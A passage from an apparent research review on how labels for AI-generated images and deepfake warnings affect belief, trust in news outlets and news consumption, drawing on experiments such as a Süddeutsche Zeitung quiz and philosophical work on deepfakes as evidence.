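A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, helps explain the doubt. Some participants were given one of three definitions of "AI-generated": AI had polished a journalist's text, written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label significantly lowered ratings only among people given the last definition and people given none. Without a definition, people seem to assume that a labelled article had no human author.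 Some doubt would be reasonable if that were true, so the problem seems to be partly that the label is vague.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested labels on images in April 2025 with 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the EU. Participants all saw the same 24 social media posts and answered yes or no to whether they believed each post's claim. There were six posts for each combination of a real or AI-generated image and a true or false claim. For example, one real photograph came with the false claim that an unknown species had appeared in Chernobyl, and one AI-generated image came with the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the series *Wednesday*.

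One group saw no labels but knew that some images might be AI-generated. Another group saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI-generated image and on nothing else. For the remaining group, a third of the posts were mislabelled, with either no label on an AI-generated image or a label on a real photograph.

The table shows how often a typical participant judged a typical post correctly. The percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's regression results. The last column combines the two groups that saw labels, as the researchers did in their main analysis.

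| Post | Correct without labels | Correct with labels |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | 84% | 86% |
| True claim, AI-generated image | 45% | 40% |
| False claim, real photograph | 72% | 68% |
| True claim, real photograph | 35% | 36% |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of the differences except the last. The labels helped people reject false claims with AI-generated images, but also made them reject more true claims with such images and accept more false claims with real photographs.

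In this experiment, d′ measures how well people told true claims from false ones, not real images from AI-generated ones. It averaged 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a small drop that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The response criterion, c, did not differ significantly between the groups. People leaned towards disbelief throughout, with an average c of −0.47 (the paper reports 0.47 because it treats true claims as the signal).

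Although c was stable on average, it changed in opposite directions for the two kinds of post. When a post had an AI-generated image, the labels made people more inclined to answer "false", but their ability to tell true claims from false ones stayed about the same, with a d′ of roughly 0.85 on the figures in the table. The label therefore worked much like a general warning on the posts that carried it. When a post had a real photograph, people became slightly more trusting, mainly of false claims.

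People also followed labels that were wrong. When some AI-generated images had no label, participants believed more of the claims that went with them, both true and false. Yet participants did not fully trust the labels. In the group with perfect labels, 67.3 per cent thought they had noticed unlabelled AI-generated images, although there were none.

Other results on images conflict. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint on two experiments with 11,044 people, also reports that labels lowered belief in true political posts. But *It Works When It Works* reports that labels on political images changed people's views of how the images were made, but not of whether the content was true. The Debrief describes a study of science posts in which an AI label made false information more credible and correct information less so. Labels are therefore likely, but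 not certain, to reduce belief in true claims, and the size of the effect probably depends on the subject and on how people understand the label.

For news pictures, the practical harm may still be small. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true posts with realistic AI-generated images, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false ones. They also note that most news organisations do not yet illustrate articles with such images. The harm will grow if more of them start to do so.

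### What the wording changes

Platforms can label an image to describe how it was made or to warn that it may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

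In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Among the differences between labels, only the one between "Manipulated" and "AI-Generated" was statistically significant. In the second experiment, telling people that an image was AI-generated lowered belief by about 0.23 standard deviations (calculated from the published effects), and adding that it could mislead people increased the drop to 0.34.

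The wording made more difference to what people said they would do. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that the label "AI-Generated" had no significant effect on willingness to share or like a post in either experiment. In the first experiment, the other three labels reduced both. People may share a striking picture because it is funny or interesting, whether or not they think it is real. More detailed labels probably would not change this. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants found detailed labels more transparent than basic ones but were no less willing to engage with the images.

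Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so their results cannot show whether stronger wording improves judgement or only increases doubt. A label such as "Manipulated" on a harmless AI-generated illustration might do more damage than "AI-Generated".

Pawelczyk and colleagues found no benefit from stronger wording on labels in Germany. They showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts, half with genuine news photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events shown had really happened. Labelling an image "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, and labelling it "Misleading" lowered belief by 0.28. Both labels came with a sentence saying that the post contained AI-generated media, which may be why they had nearly the same effect.

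Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling harmful false content as false, not just as AI-generated, which would give people the information they need about the claim. But platforms could not apply "false" labels nearly as widely as AI labels, because software can add an AI label from data in the file, whereas somebody has to check whether a claim is true.

### Extra trust in whatever has no label

If a platform labels some items, people may conclude that it has checked the rest. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect in 2020. In their experiments, fact-checking warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe headlines without a warning. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a warning in the first experiment lowered belief in the flagged headlines by about 0.032 and raised belief in the others by about 0.011. Larger warnings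 in the second experiment increased both effects, but the fall in belief was still about three times the rise.

This ratio matters because platforms miss many false items. At three to one, warnings would increase total belief in false headlines if more than about three went unflagged for each one flagged.

Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels. In each group that saw labels, only three of the six AI-generated images had one. The labels lowered belief in labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

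Much of this extra belief may have been justified. Belief rose by 0.024 for genuine photographs but by only 0.011 for unlabelled AI-generated images, and the second increase could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to establish that the two increases differ. If they do, even incomplete labelling helped people tell real events from invented ones, because it lowered belief in the labelled fakes and raised belief mainly in genuine photographs.

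Höltervennhoff and colleagues included real photographs with false claims in their experiment, and these were the unlabelled posts that participants became more likely to believe. Pawelczyk and colleagues could not have detected this problem because all their genuine photographs showed real events. An accurate AI label may make it slightly easier to pass off old photographs as new ones, as people often do on social media.

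The effect does not appear in every experiment. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in belief in unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, while *It Works When It Works* reports almost no overall change for unlabelled AI-generated images. The second preprint attributes the lack of change to two effects that cancelled out, as the absence of a label made an image seem more authentic but having seen labels earlier made people more sceptical.

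That added scepticism resembles what a general warning might produce, so a label's effects can extend beyond the item it marks. But there is little sign that labels damage trust more widely. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, participants who saw AI labels trusted the news as much afterwards as those who saw none. The participants saw labelled headlines for only a few minutes, so the experiments can't show how years of labels would affect trust.

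### Flagged fakes that still shape opinion

A label can convince people that a video is fake without removing the video's influence. Psychologists have long found that written misinformation, too, often affects people's reasoning even after they have accepted a correction. They call this the continued influence effect.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested deepfake warnings in three preregistered experiments. Besides the general warning described earlier, they used a specific one, which told participants that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the first experiment, 75 Americans read this warning and watched the deepfake of a local official admitting to a bribe. Another 100 watched a version in which background noise hid the incriminating words. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant "impossible to say", the average rating of the official's guilt was 0.87 after the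 flagged deepfake and −0.40 after the version with hidden words.

The second experiment added unflagged deepfakes and real recordings. The third took place in Britain in 2024 and used a new video, in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. The table shows the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | Flagged as a deepfake |
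|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real recording | 89.7% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real recording | 83.3% | 78.9% |

The flag greatly reduced the deepfakes' influence, but about half the participants still relied on them. Some people rejected the warning, but many who accepted it were influenced too. Across Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, between 45 and 54 per cent of participants who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake still judged the person guilty because of the video.

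Clark and Lewandowsky say these participants knew the video was fake, which seems too strong, because the group apparently included people who had answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether it was a deepfake. Someone who thinks a video may be fake can consistently think the person in it may be guilty. The story was also invented, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot, much as film viewers consider a character guilty although they know an actor is playing him. The continued influence is probably real, but these experiments may exaggerate it.

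In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake were much more convinced that it was fake after the specific warning than after the general one, with average ratings of 1.88 and 0.18. Yet their ratings of guilt were almost the same, at 0.62 and 0.73. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but there is no sign that the specific warning made people much more willing to disregard the video.

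Mistakenly flagging a real recording can also reduce belief in it, but doesn't always. Belief fell when the real recording of the bribe confession was flagged. Flagging the real recording of the influencer had little effect, and viewers still leaned towards thinking it was genuine.

Spearing and colleagues found a similar continued influence in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a politician as the driver. A warning that the video had been flagged and that its content was "likely to be false" reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still thought him more likely to be guilty than people who had not seen the video did. In the second experiment, some participants also learned that the witness had convictions for fraud. This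 information and the warning together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike an unexplained event. The briefing did not identify the driver, so viewers who rejected the accusation had no other explanation. If Spearing and colleagues are right, a correction should work better when it includes what really happened, but their experiments did not test that. The word "likely" also left viewers some reason to suspect the politician.

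Real politicians can lose support in the same way. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report experiments that followed people in the United States and the Netherlands over several days. Petrova (2026) describes the experiments in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In 2021, more than 3,000 adults watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, sympathising with the Capitol rioters. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

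Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell, most of all among supporters. Showing some participants a point-by-point fact-check straight afterwards lowered their belief in the video further but did not repair the politician's reputation. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, with or without a fact-check. Repeated exposure might prolong it, since watching the video twice did more harm to Pelosi's reputation, though not to Buma's.

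It can be reasonable for people to be influenced by content even after a label tells them it is AI-generated. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which messages were as persuasive with an AI label as without one. A good argument for a policy is still good if an AI wrote it, whereas a confession is evidence only if the person really made it.

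### Marking genuine content instead

Labels on fakes will always miss some, so another approach is to mark genuine pictures. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has developed a standard for this. A camera or editing program that supports it adds to the file a record of where the picture came from and how it has been edited. A cryptographic signature makes later changes to the record detectable. YouTube uses these records to add the note "Captured with a camera" to some videos.

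The best experimental support comes from Pennycook and colleagues' experiment with headlines. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, marking some headlines as "Verified" removed the implied truth effect. This makes sense, because readers have less reason to assume an unmarked headline has been checked when checked headlines carry a mark. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also recommend exploring marks for authentic and credible information, noting that their participants, like those in Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis, doubted true claims more readily than they believed false ones.

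But a "Verified" label on a headline applies to the claim, while a signed record covers only the file's history. A real photograph of a flood ten years ago would keep its valid record if somebody posted it as a picture of today's flood. People may not notice the difference. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Feng and colleagues on similar records of origin, in which participants confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content. A mark of origin could therefore make false claims posted with real photographs more believable. People also believed such posts more when AI-generated images carried labels.

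The absence of a mark could also mislead people. A picture's record of origin disappears when somebody takes a screenshot or uses a platform that does not support the standard, and many older pictures never had one. If viewers come to expect a mark on every genuine picture, they may doubt those without one. Neither Pawelczyk and colleagues nor Höltervennhoff and colleagues included marks of origin in their experiments, so their results cannot show how much trust genuine pictures would lose. The loss would probably be greatest for witnesses who have old phones or no reason to think about metadata, and their pictures are often the only record of an event.

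## Trust in news and the choice of sources

People who cannot tell by looking whether a picture is real can still check who published it. Doubts about pictures could therefore lead them to rely on outlets with a good record, but could also make them distrust those outlets or avoid news altogether.

### Uncertainty after a fake video

In their July 2026 slides, *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick among the reasons to fear that AI fakes will damage trust in the media. Vaccari and Chadwick showed each of 2,005 people in Britain one of three versions of Jordan Peele's warning video, in which a fake Barack Obama crudely insults Donald Trump. Two versions, lasting 4 and 26 seconds, stopped after the insult. The full version went on to reveal Peele speaking the words.

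Vaccari and Chadwick then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump by that name. Between 15 and 17 per cent of each group said yes, so hiding the trick did not deceive more people, but it did leave more of them unsure. Some 35 per cent of those who saw the shortest clip and 37 per cent of those who saw the longer one answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5 per cent of those who saw the full video.

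The unsure viewers also trusted political news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale, even after Vaccari and Chadwick adjusted for how much they had trusted it beforehand. They concluded that deepfakes lower trust by creating uncertainty. The link from uncertainty to lower trust is the weakest part of their argument, because they assigned the videos at random but not the uncertainty, and unsure viewers may have differed from the others in other ways. The estimated effect through uncertainty was also only 0.015 points, and average trust was almost the same whichever version of the video people saw.

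### Doubting claims without losing trust in institutions

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, measured belief in particular claims and trust in institutions separately. In 2022 they showed people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. The 6,127 participants, including a control group, then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements from 1 to 4, and said how much they trusted seven institutions, such as journalists, scientists and the government.

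In the United States, ordinary news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false statements by 0.14 points and in true statements by 0.13, which looks like blanket distrust. Fact-checks that drew attention to whoever had made a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. Fact-checks were the only measure that improved discernment between true and false statements, and they did so only in the United States. In Poland the news coverage made discernment worse, and in Hong Kong no measure had a significant effect.

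Most measures did not change trust in institutions in any of the three countries. People became warier of individual statements without saying that they trusted journalists or scientists less. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, the effects on belief had disappeared. Each person saw only five statements, so the sizes of these effects may depend heavily on which statements the researchers chose.

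Hoes and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of belief in true statements by adding the context that misinformation is not widespread. In the United States, news coverage with this context lowered belief in true statements as much as coverage without it. The change may have been too subtle, since more than a third of participants failed a question that checked whether they had noticed what their posts emphasised. *Striking the balance between fake and real* describes a similar test, in which some warnings presented the threat of misinformation alongside the abundance of honest information. Discernment did not change overall, and people's existing trust in the media strongly influenced how they responded.

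### An AI quiz for newspaper readers

Campante and colleagues studied whether people who have become more doubtful change where they get their news, which survey experiments can't show. They worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited people to take a short quiz, emailing subscribers and showing a pop-up window to one per cent of its website's visitors. Of the 17,199 people who took the quiz, 16,195 were subscribers.

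Each reader got one of two quizzes at random. In the AI quiz, readers saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image, and had to pick the image made with AI. In the control quiz, they saw the same real photographs, along with the original photographs on which the AI images were based, and had to say in which countries the photographs were taken.

Readers got 28 per cent of the AI questions right and 88.4 per cent of the geography questions. The low score partly reflects the format, because readers chose between "left", "right", "both" and "none", and random guessing would have scored 25 per cent. Only about 2 per cent of readers got all three AI questions right, and 36 per cent got none. The AI quiz was meant to make readers experience failure, and it did. Readers rated its difficulty at 4.7 out of 6, compared with 1.5 for the control quiz.

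The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. Concern in the control group already averaged about 5.5 out of 6, so there was little room for a larger rise. Trust fell for every outlet and platform in the survey. The changes in standard deviations in the table are calculated from the published results.

| Outlet or platform | Average trust in the control group, out of 3 | Change in points | Change in standard deviations |
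|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.05 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −0.04 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −0.06 |

The overall fall in trust was 0.05 standard deviations in the July 2026 slides and 0.1 in an earlier paper with the same title (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025). Both figures may describe the same change. Trust in a typical outlet fell by 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations, but the average of all six ratings fell by about 0.09. An average varies less from person to person than a single rating does, so the same fall is larger when measured in standard deviations. Either way, the fall was very small. For the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, it was equivalent to about one reader in fifty rating the newspaper one point lower.

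Campante and colleagues could link about 6,000 of the same readers to records of their browsing and subscriptions. Over the three days after the quiz, the AI quiz group's daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5 per cent relative to the control group, with a wide margin of error (about 0.3 to 4.6 per cent). The difference then shrank, and from the sixth day onwards it could have been due to chance.

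After five months, about 3 per cent of the AI quiz group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4 per cent of the control group. Campante and colleagues report a 1.1 percentage point gain in retention and a one-third fall in cancellations, which they value at €456,000 a year for the newspaper. The gain is based on a difference of roughly 35 cancellations. A difference of that size would arise by chance about once in a hundred such experiments.

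### Why a paper might gain readers as trust falls

Campante and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, and each outlet gives them a signal made up of the truth plus some error. The variance of the signal measures how large the errors tend to be, and demand for an outlet falls as its variance rises.

AI fakes add the same variance, Δ, to every outlet. This alone would hurt the best outlets, because everyone's errors would grow and the difference between good and bad reporting would matter less. But a trusted outlet can check its pictures and keep out part of Δ. The size of that part depends on a parameter α between 0 and 1.

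Suppose a good newspaper has a variance of 1 and a rival has a variance of 3. For illustration, suppose too that readers divide their attention in inverse proportion to variance, as a statistician would weight two independent measurements.

| | Newspaper's variance | Rival's variance | Newspaper's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI fakes | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Fakes add 2 to both | 3 | 5 | 62.5% |
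| The newspaper keeps out three-quarters of its addition | 1.5 | 5 | 77% |

In the last row, the newspaper has become less reliable, so readers are right to trust it less. They are also right to read it more, because the rival's reliability has fallen faster. The newspaper gains readers only if its variance grows by a smaller proportion than the rival's. The rival's variance grew by two-thirds, so the newspaper has to keep out at least two-thirds of the new errors. A newspaper that checked pictures only a little better than its rivals would lose readers as well as trust.

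Campante and colleagues extend the model to let outlets decide how much to spend on protection and what to charge. Better outlets then invest more, and trustworthy ones can raise their prices. Using a different model, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) find in *The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem* that without adequate regulation, including protection of intellectual property, the amount of truthful information may fall while the share of misinformation rises. The two results could both hold, since one careful newspaper could win readers while journalism as a whole shrinks.

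### How well the experiment supports the model

The trust ratings fit the model only loosely. If readers thought that the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* could keep fakes out, their trust in it should have fallen less than their trust in social media. It fell by fewer points than trust in *Bild*, Instagram and X, but the falls were about equal in standard deviations. Ratings for X and TikTok also started so low that they could not fall much further.

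Campante and colleagues tracked visits only to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s own pages, so they can't tell whether readers switched to it from other sources, as the model implies, or read more news everywhere. The AI quiz also didn't change how much readers said they would pay, although the model predicts greater demand.

The quiz may also have worked as advertising for the newspaper that ran it. Readers who had just failed to spot three fakes may have been grateful for the lesson. Campante and colleagues checked some simpler versions of this explanation. The extra visits did not come from people returning to the newspaper's surveys, and readers who took the AI quiz did not click on more articles about AI. They also found no sign that a hard quiz is enough by itself, because control readers who found the geography questions hard behaved much like those who found them easy. These checks do not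 rule out goodwill, and a quiz from a university or a government agency would provide a better test.

The timing is puzzling too. The extra visits faded within about three weeks, yet the difference in subscriptions kept growing, from 0.4 points after two months to 1.2 after five. People may only think about cancelling when a payment is due, so a changed opinion of the paper could take months to affect subscriptions. But this explanation requires the new opinion to last, and a follow-up survey in February 2026 found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any outlet.

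The follow-up used a different sample of 1,683 people, so it doesn't track how the original readers' views changed. These respondents gave the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* an average trust score of 2.997 out of 3, so there was almost no variation in which to detect an effect. The result for concern is more informative because its margin of error excludes anything close to the original rise of 0.31 standard deviations. The worry caused by the quiz therefore probably did not last a year.

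A second, larger trial with the same newspaper, run in September 2025, could settle some of these questions. Its registry entry is *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025). The researchers raised the planned sample from about 100,000 subscribers to 150,000, in three equal groups. One group received an article with a quiz that taught them to spot deepfake videos, another received an ordinary article, and the third received no email. The registry lists the trial as completed, but neither it nor the July 2026 slides give results.

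The third group will help show how much of the effect comes merely from receiving an email from the newspaper. However, the registered outcomes are browsing and subscriptions, not trust, so the trial could confirm that lessons about deepfakes are good for business without showing whether they make readers more or less trusting.

### People without a newspaper they trust

About 94 per cent of the people who took the first quiz already subscribed to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, and nearly half were 60 or older. The subscribers already had a news source to turn to when they became worried about fakes. *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), the plan registered before the experiment, included a comparison of subscribers with other visitors. But only 1,004 non-subscribers took part, and the slides do not give separate results for them.

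According to the slides, heavy readers, who averaged 11.5 visits a day, made about a quarter of a visit more a day after the AI quiz. Light readers showed no detectable change, but they visited so rarely that a rise or fall of a fifth cannot be ruled out. It is therefore unclear whether a warning attracts people with only a weak tie to a newspaper.

Without a trusted source, difficulty judging news may have the opposite effect. Choi (2026), in *The Modality-Congruent Carryover Effect*, showed people fake celebrity news on social media, as text and as video. People who struggled to tell whether the news was authentic became less confident in their own judgement. They then found later, unrelated items less credible and were less willing to engage with them. Some of this caution was healthy, since those items were also fake or potentially fake, but losing confidence does not help people recognise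 reliable news.

The wider public has not moved towards trusted outlets in recent years. The *Digital News Report* (Reuters Institute, 2026) draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. More people now get news from social media and video networks than from television or from news organisations' own websites and apps. Trust in news is at its lowest since the series began in 2015, and according to The Decoder, 37 per cent of people say they trust most news.

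These figures do not refute the German experiment, because people move to social media for many reasons unrelated to AI fakes, and the survey can't show what they would have done without warnings. The figures also don't show that people have come to distrust everything. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports that trust in most individual news brands is holding up in most markets. Overall trust can fall even if nobody thinks less of any outlet, because people now get more of their news through channels they never trusted much.

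Jim Egan, the report's lead author, says that some people respond to this confusion by disengaging, while others rely on whatever appears in their feeds (University of Oxford, 2026). He adds that many are unsure what to trust, although people still largely trust the providers they know best. Campante and colleagues' model does not allow for disengagement or reliance on feeds, because it assumes that readers always look for the most accurate signal.

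Some people who doubt the news turn to a chatbot. One in ten respondents now uses AI chatbots for news, up three percentage points in a year. The Decoder reports that using them to check whether a source is reliable is especially common in places with little press freedom, such as Turkey and Hong Kong, or little trust in news, such as Hungary and Romania. In those places, a warning about AI fakes could lead people to consult another AI system instead of a newspaper. Only 20 per cent of the public trusts news from chatbots, compared with 44 per cent of those who use them for news.

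### Tips that build trust in reliable news

Most media literacy tips tell people what to doubt, but tips can also tell them what to trust. Pfänder and Altay argue that if people reject too much true news, interventions should focus on increasing trust in reliable information. In a 2024 paper, Altay, De Angelis and Hoes reported that tips promoting reliable news improved discernment and raised trust in traditional media, whereas the German quiz slightly lowered trust in a newspaper and two public broadcasters.

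Lorko, Čavojová and Šrol (2026) found in *Brief and Effective* that ordinary media literacy tips improved Slovaks' discernment of news about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. In contrast, none of the tips that Hoes and colleagues tested improved discernment in the United States or Poland. The countries, tips and news items all differed, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

Advice to trust news more could mean two things. A general message that most news is reliable would make people accept more of everything, just as blanket distrust makes them accept less. Advice to rely on particular outlets, or on outlets that show signs of being careful, could improve discernment if those outlets are more accurate, even among people who can't judge the pictures at all. This advice also won't become outdated when image generators stop making visible mistakes.

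An outlet can be more reliable on some subjects than on others. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* gives the example of a news organisation that is fairly impartial about domestic affairs but biased about other countries. It also cites the mainstream coverage of Iraq's alleged weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. It says that more trust in mainstream news may still do more good than harm, especially where trust is low. But readers who believe a story because of its publisher have little protection against that publisher's errors.

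## How much suspicion is warranted

People who believe a genuine video less after a warning judge that video less accurately, but they have not necessarily made a mistake, because they can't be sure which videos are genuine. If fakes are common enough, they are right to believe every convincing video a little less, including genuine ones. How much doubt is correct depends on how common fakes are, how well people can recognise them, and how much harm comes from believing a fake or doubting a genuine video.

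### What a video is worth as evidence

The basic reason to doubt videos is that convincing fakes make each one weaker evidence, as the philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021). A video is evidence of an event because it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it did not. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people trusted videos more than sketches or spoken claims partly because convincing fakes were slow and expensive to make. When fakes are quick and cheap to make, it is more likely that a video exists of something that never happened.

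Fallis compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes, some of which have nearly the same coloured bands as venomous coral snakes. Where king snakes are common, the bands are a less reliable sign that a snake is dangerous.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose you have heard a rumour that a mayor took a bribe, and you think there is a 10 per cent chance it is true, or odds of 1 to 9. Then a clip appears that seems to show the mayor taking the money. Your new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely such a clip is to appear if the mayor is guilty than if the mayor is innocent.

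| | When fakes were hard to make | When fakes are easy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a clip if the mayor took the bribe | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of such a clip if the mayor did not | 0.02% | 1% |
| How many times likelier the clip is if the mayor did | 1,000 | 20 |
| Odds of guilt after seeing the clip | 1,000 to 9 | 20 to 9 |
| Probability of guilt | 99% | 69% |

A viewer who is 69 rather than 99 per cent sure of guilt has reasoned correctly, even if the clip is genuine, though an experiment that showed only this clip would record a loss of trust. The clip is still good evidence, since it raises the probability of guilt from 10 to 69 per cent. Someone who dismisses the clip because it could be AI, and goes back to 10 per cent, is further from the right answer than someone who believes every video and stays at 99.

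The most important figure in the table, the 1 per cent, varies from video to video. In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) compares a clip of a politician using a slur with a clip of the same politician uttering a platitude. Both are equally easy to fake, but hardly anybody has a reason to fake the platitude, so viewers can trust that clip much as before. He also imagines that a politician's opponents plan to fake a slur, then cancel the plan because a genuine recording turns up. No fake exists, but viewers could easily have seen one. Harris concludes that the threat depends on how likely relevant fakes are to exist, not just on how many there are.

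The total number of deepfakes is a poor guide to how much to doubt a particular video. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace tracked about 15,000 deepfakes on the web, 96 per cent of them pornographic (Rini 2020, *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*). As Harris argues, such fakes do little to weaken the evidence from a video of a politician giving a speech.

The publisher matters for the same reason. If no bribe took place, the chance that a newspaper that checks its footage would publish the clip of the mayor is probably well below 1 per cent. Doubt is warranted mainly for damaging clips from unknown accounts.

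### Recordings as a check on what people say

Fallis's argument is about what one viewer should conclude from one video. Rini worries more about what happens when everybody trusts recordings less. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because they support people's trust in one another's word. Sometimes a recording corrects a false statement directly. President Richard Nixon denied for months that he knew in advance of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office proved otherwise in 1974 and he resigned.

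Rini thinks recordings do more good by encouraging people to be truthful and careful than by being played. People who know that a camera may have been running have a reason to be both, even if they are not especially honest. This is close to Sperber's view that speakers are honest because listeners may catch them out. If listeners stop accepting recordings as proof, speakers have less to fear, and ordinary testimony becomes less reliable too.

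Her main fear is therefore that "increasingly savvy information consumers will come to reflexively distrust all recordings", rather than that people will believe deepfakes. A recording would then be only as credible as the reputation of whoever made it, like a painting or a spoken report. On this argument, doubt that is reasonable for each viewer could still leave everybody worse off, because people would lie more freely and no single viewer would bear the resulting harm.

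The obvious objection is that people have long known about doctored photographs without any such collapse. Rini replies that video grips people more than still pictures do. She also points out that a second recording used to strongly support a doubtful first one, but someone with deepfake software could fake the second as easily as the first. She describes her claim that recording has made people more truthful as a suspicion, and her examples come from a few famous political cases.

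In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) rejects Rini's assumption that watching a video has been almost like seeing the event, with no need to rely on anybody's honesty. He argues that trust in recordings always rested on social practices. He draws on the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's account of instruments, in which a thermometer reading is worth believing only because people design, use and maintain thermometers properly. In the same way, readers can trust a press photograph because news organisations treat manipulation as misconduct and punish it.

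Habgood-Coote supports this with history. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of "spirits", the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph after that. In 1871 the portrait photographer Eugène Appert used actors, cut-out heads and retouching to produce scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune. In 1898 film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War, and the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked. Press photographers later earned trust by making truthfulness part of their professional identity and "faker" an insult. If fakery on this scale made recordings worthless, Habgood-Coote says, nobody could ever have learned much from them.

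This is a good answer to the claim that deepfakes will destroy the value of all recordings, but it is less reassuring about how much value remains. Habgood-Coote regards the loss as one of degree, but such a loss can be large, as in the example of the mayor, where the clip became fifty times weaker as evidence. The norms he describes bind professionals who have a reputation to protect, not anonymous accounts. He also took comfort from how crude deepfakes were in 2022, when a fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky had a head that did not sit properly on its neck. That reassurance no longer holds, at least for still images, since Pavão's viewers could barely tell hand-picked fakes from photographs. The history also supports suspicion, because newspaper readers of the 1890s had good reason to doubt the pictures.

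Despite their dispute, Rini and Habgood-Coote both give people reason to judge video by its source. Rini fears that video will become a kind of testimony, which would make this necessary. On Habgood-Coote's account, people have always judged video this way, and the useful response is to strengthen the institutions that make some sources worth trusting.

### When to call an item fake

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, reply to Fallis that a signal can stay useful even when fakes are common. Their example is insects that visit flowers for pollen, some of which only look as if they have any. If a false flower wastes only a little time and missing a real one does serious harm, insects do best to keep visiting, even when most flowers are false. But if the false flowers eat insects, a few may be enough to make visiting a bad idea. So the right response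 depends on how much harm each error does as well as on how often fakes occur.

Signal detection theory turns this into a rule. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of fakes among the items a person comes across. When the person looks at an item and gets some impression of it, the evidence ratio is the chance that a fake would give this impression divided by the chance that a genuine item would.

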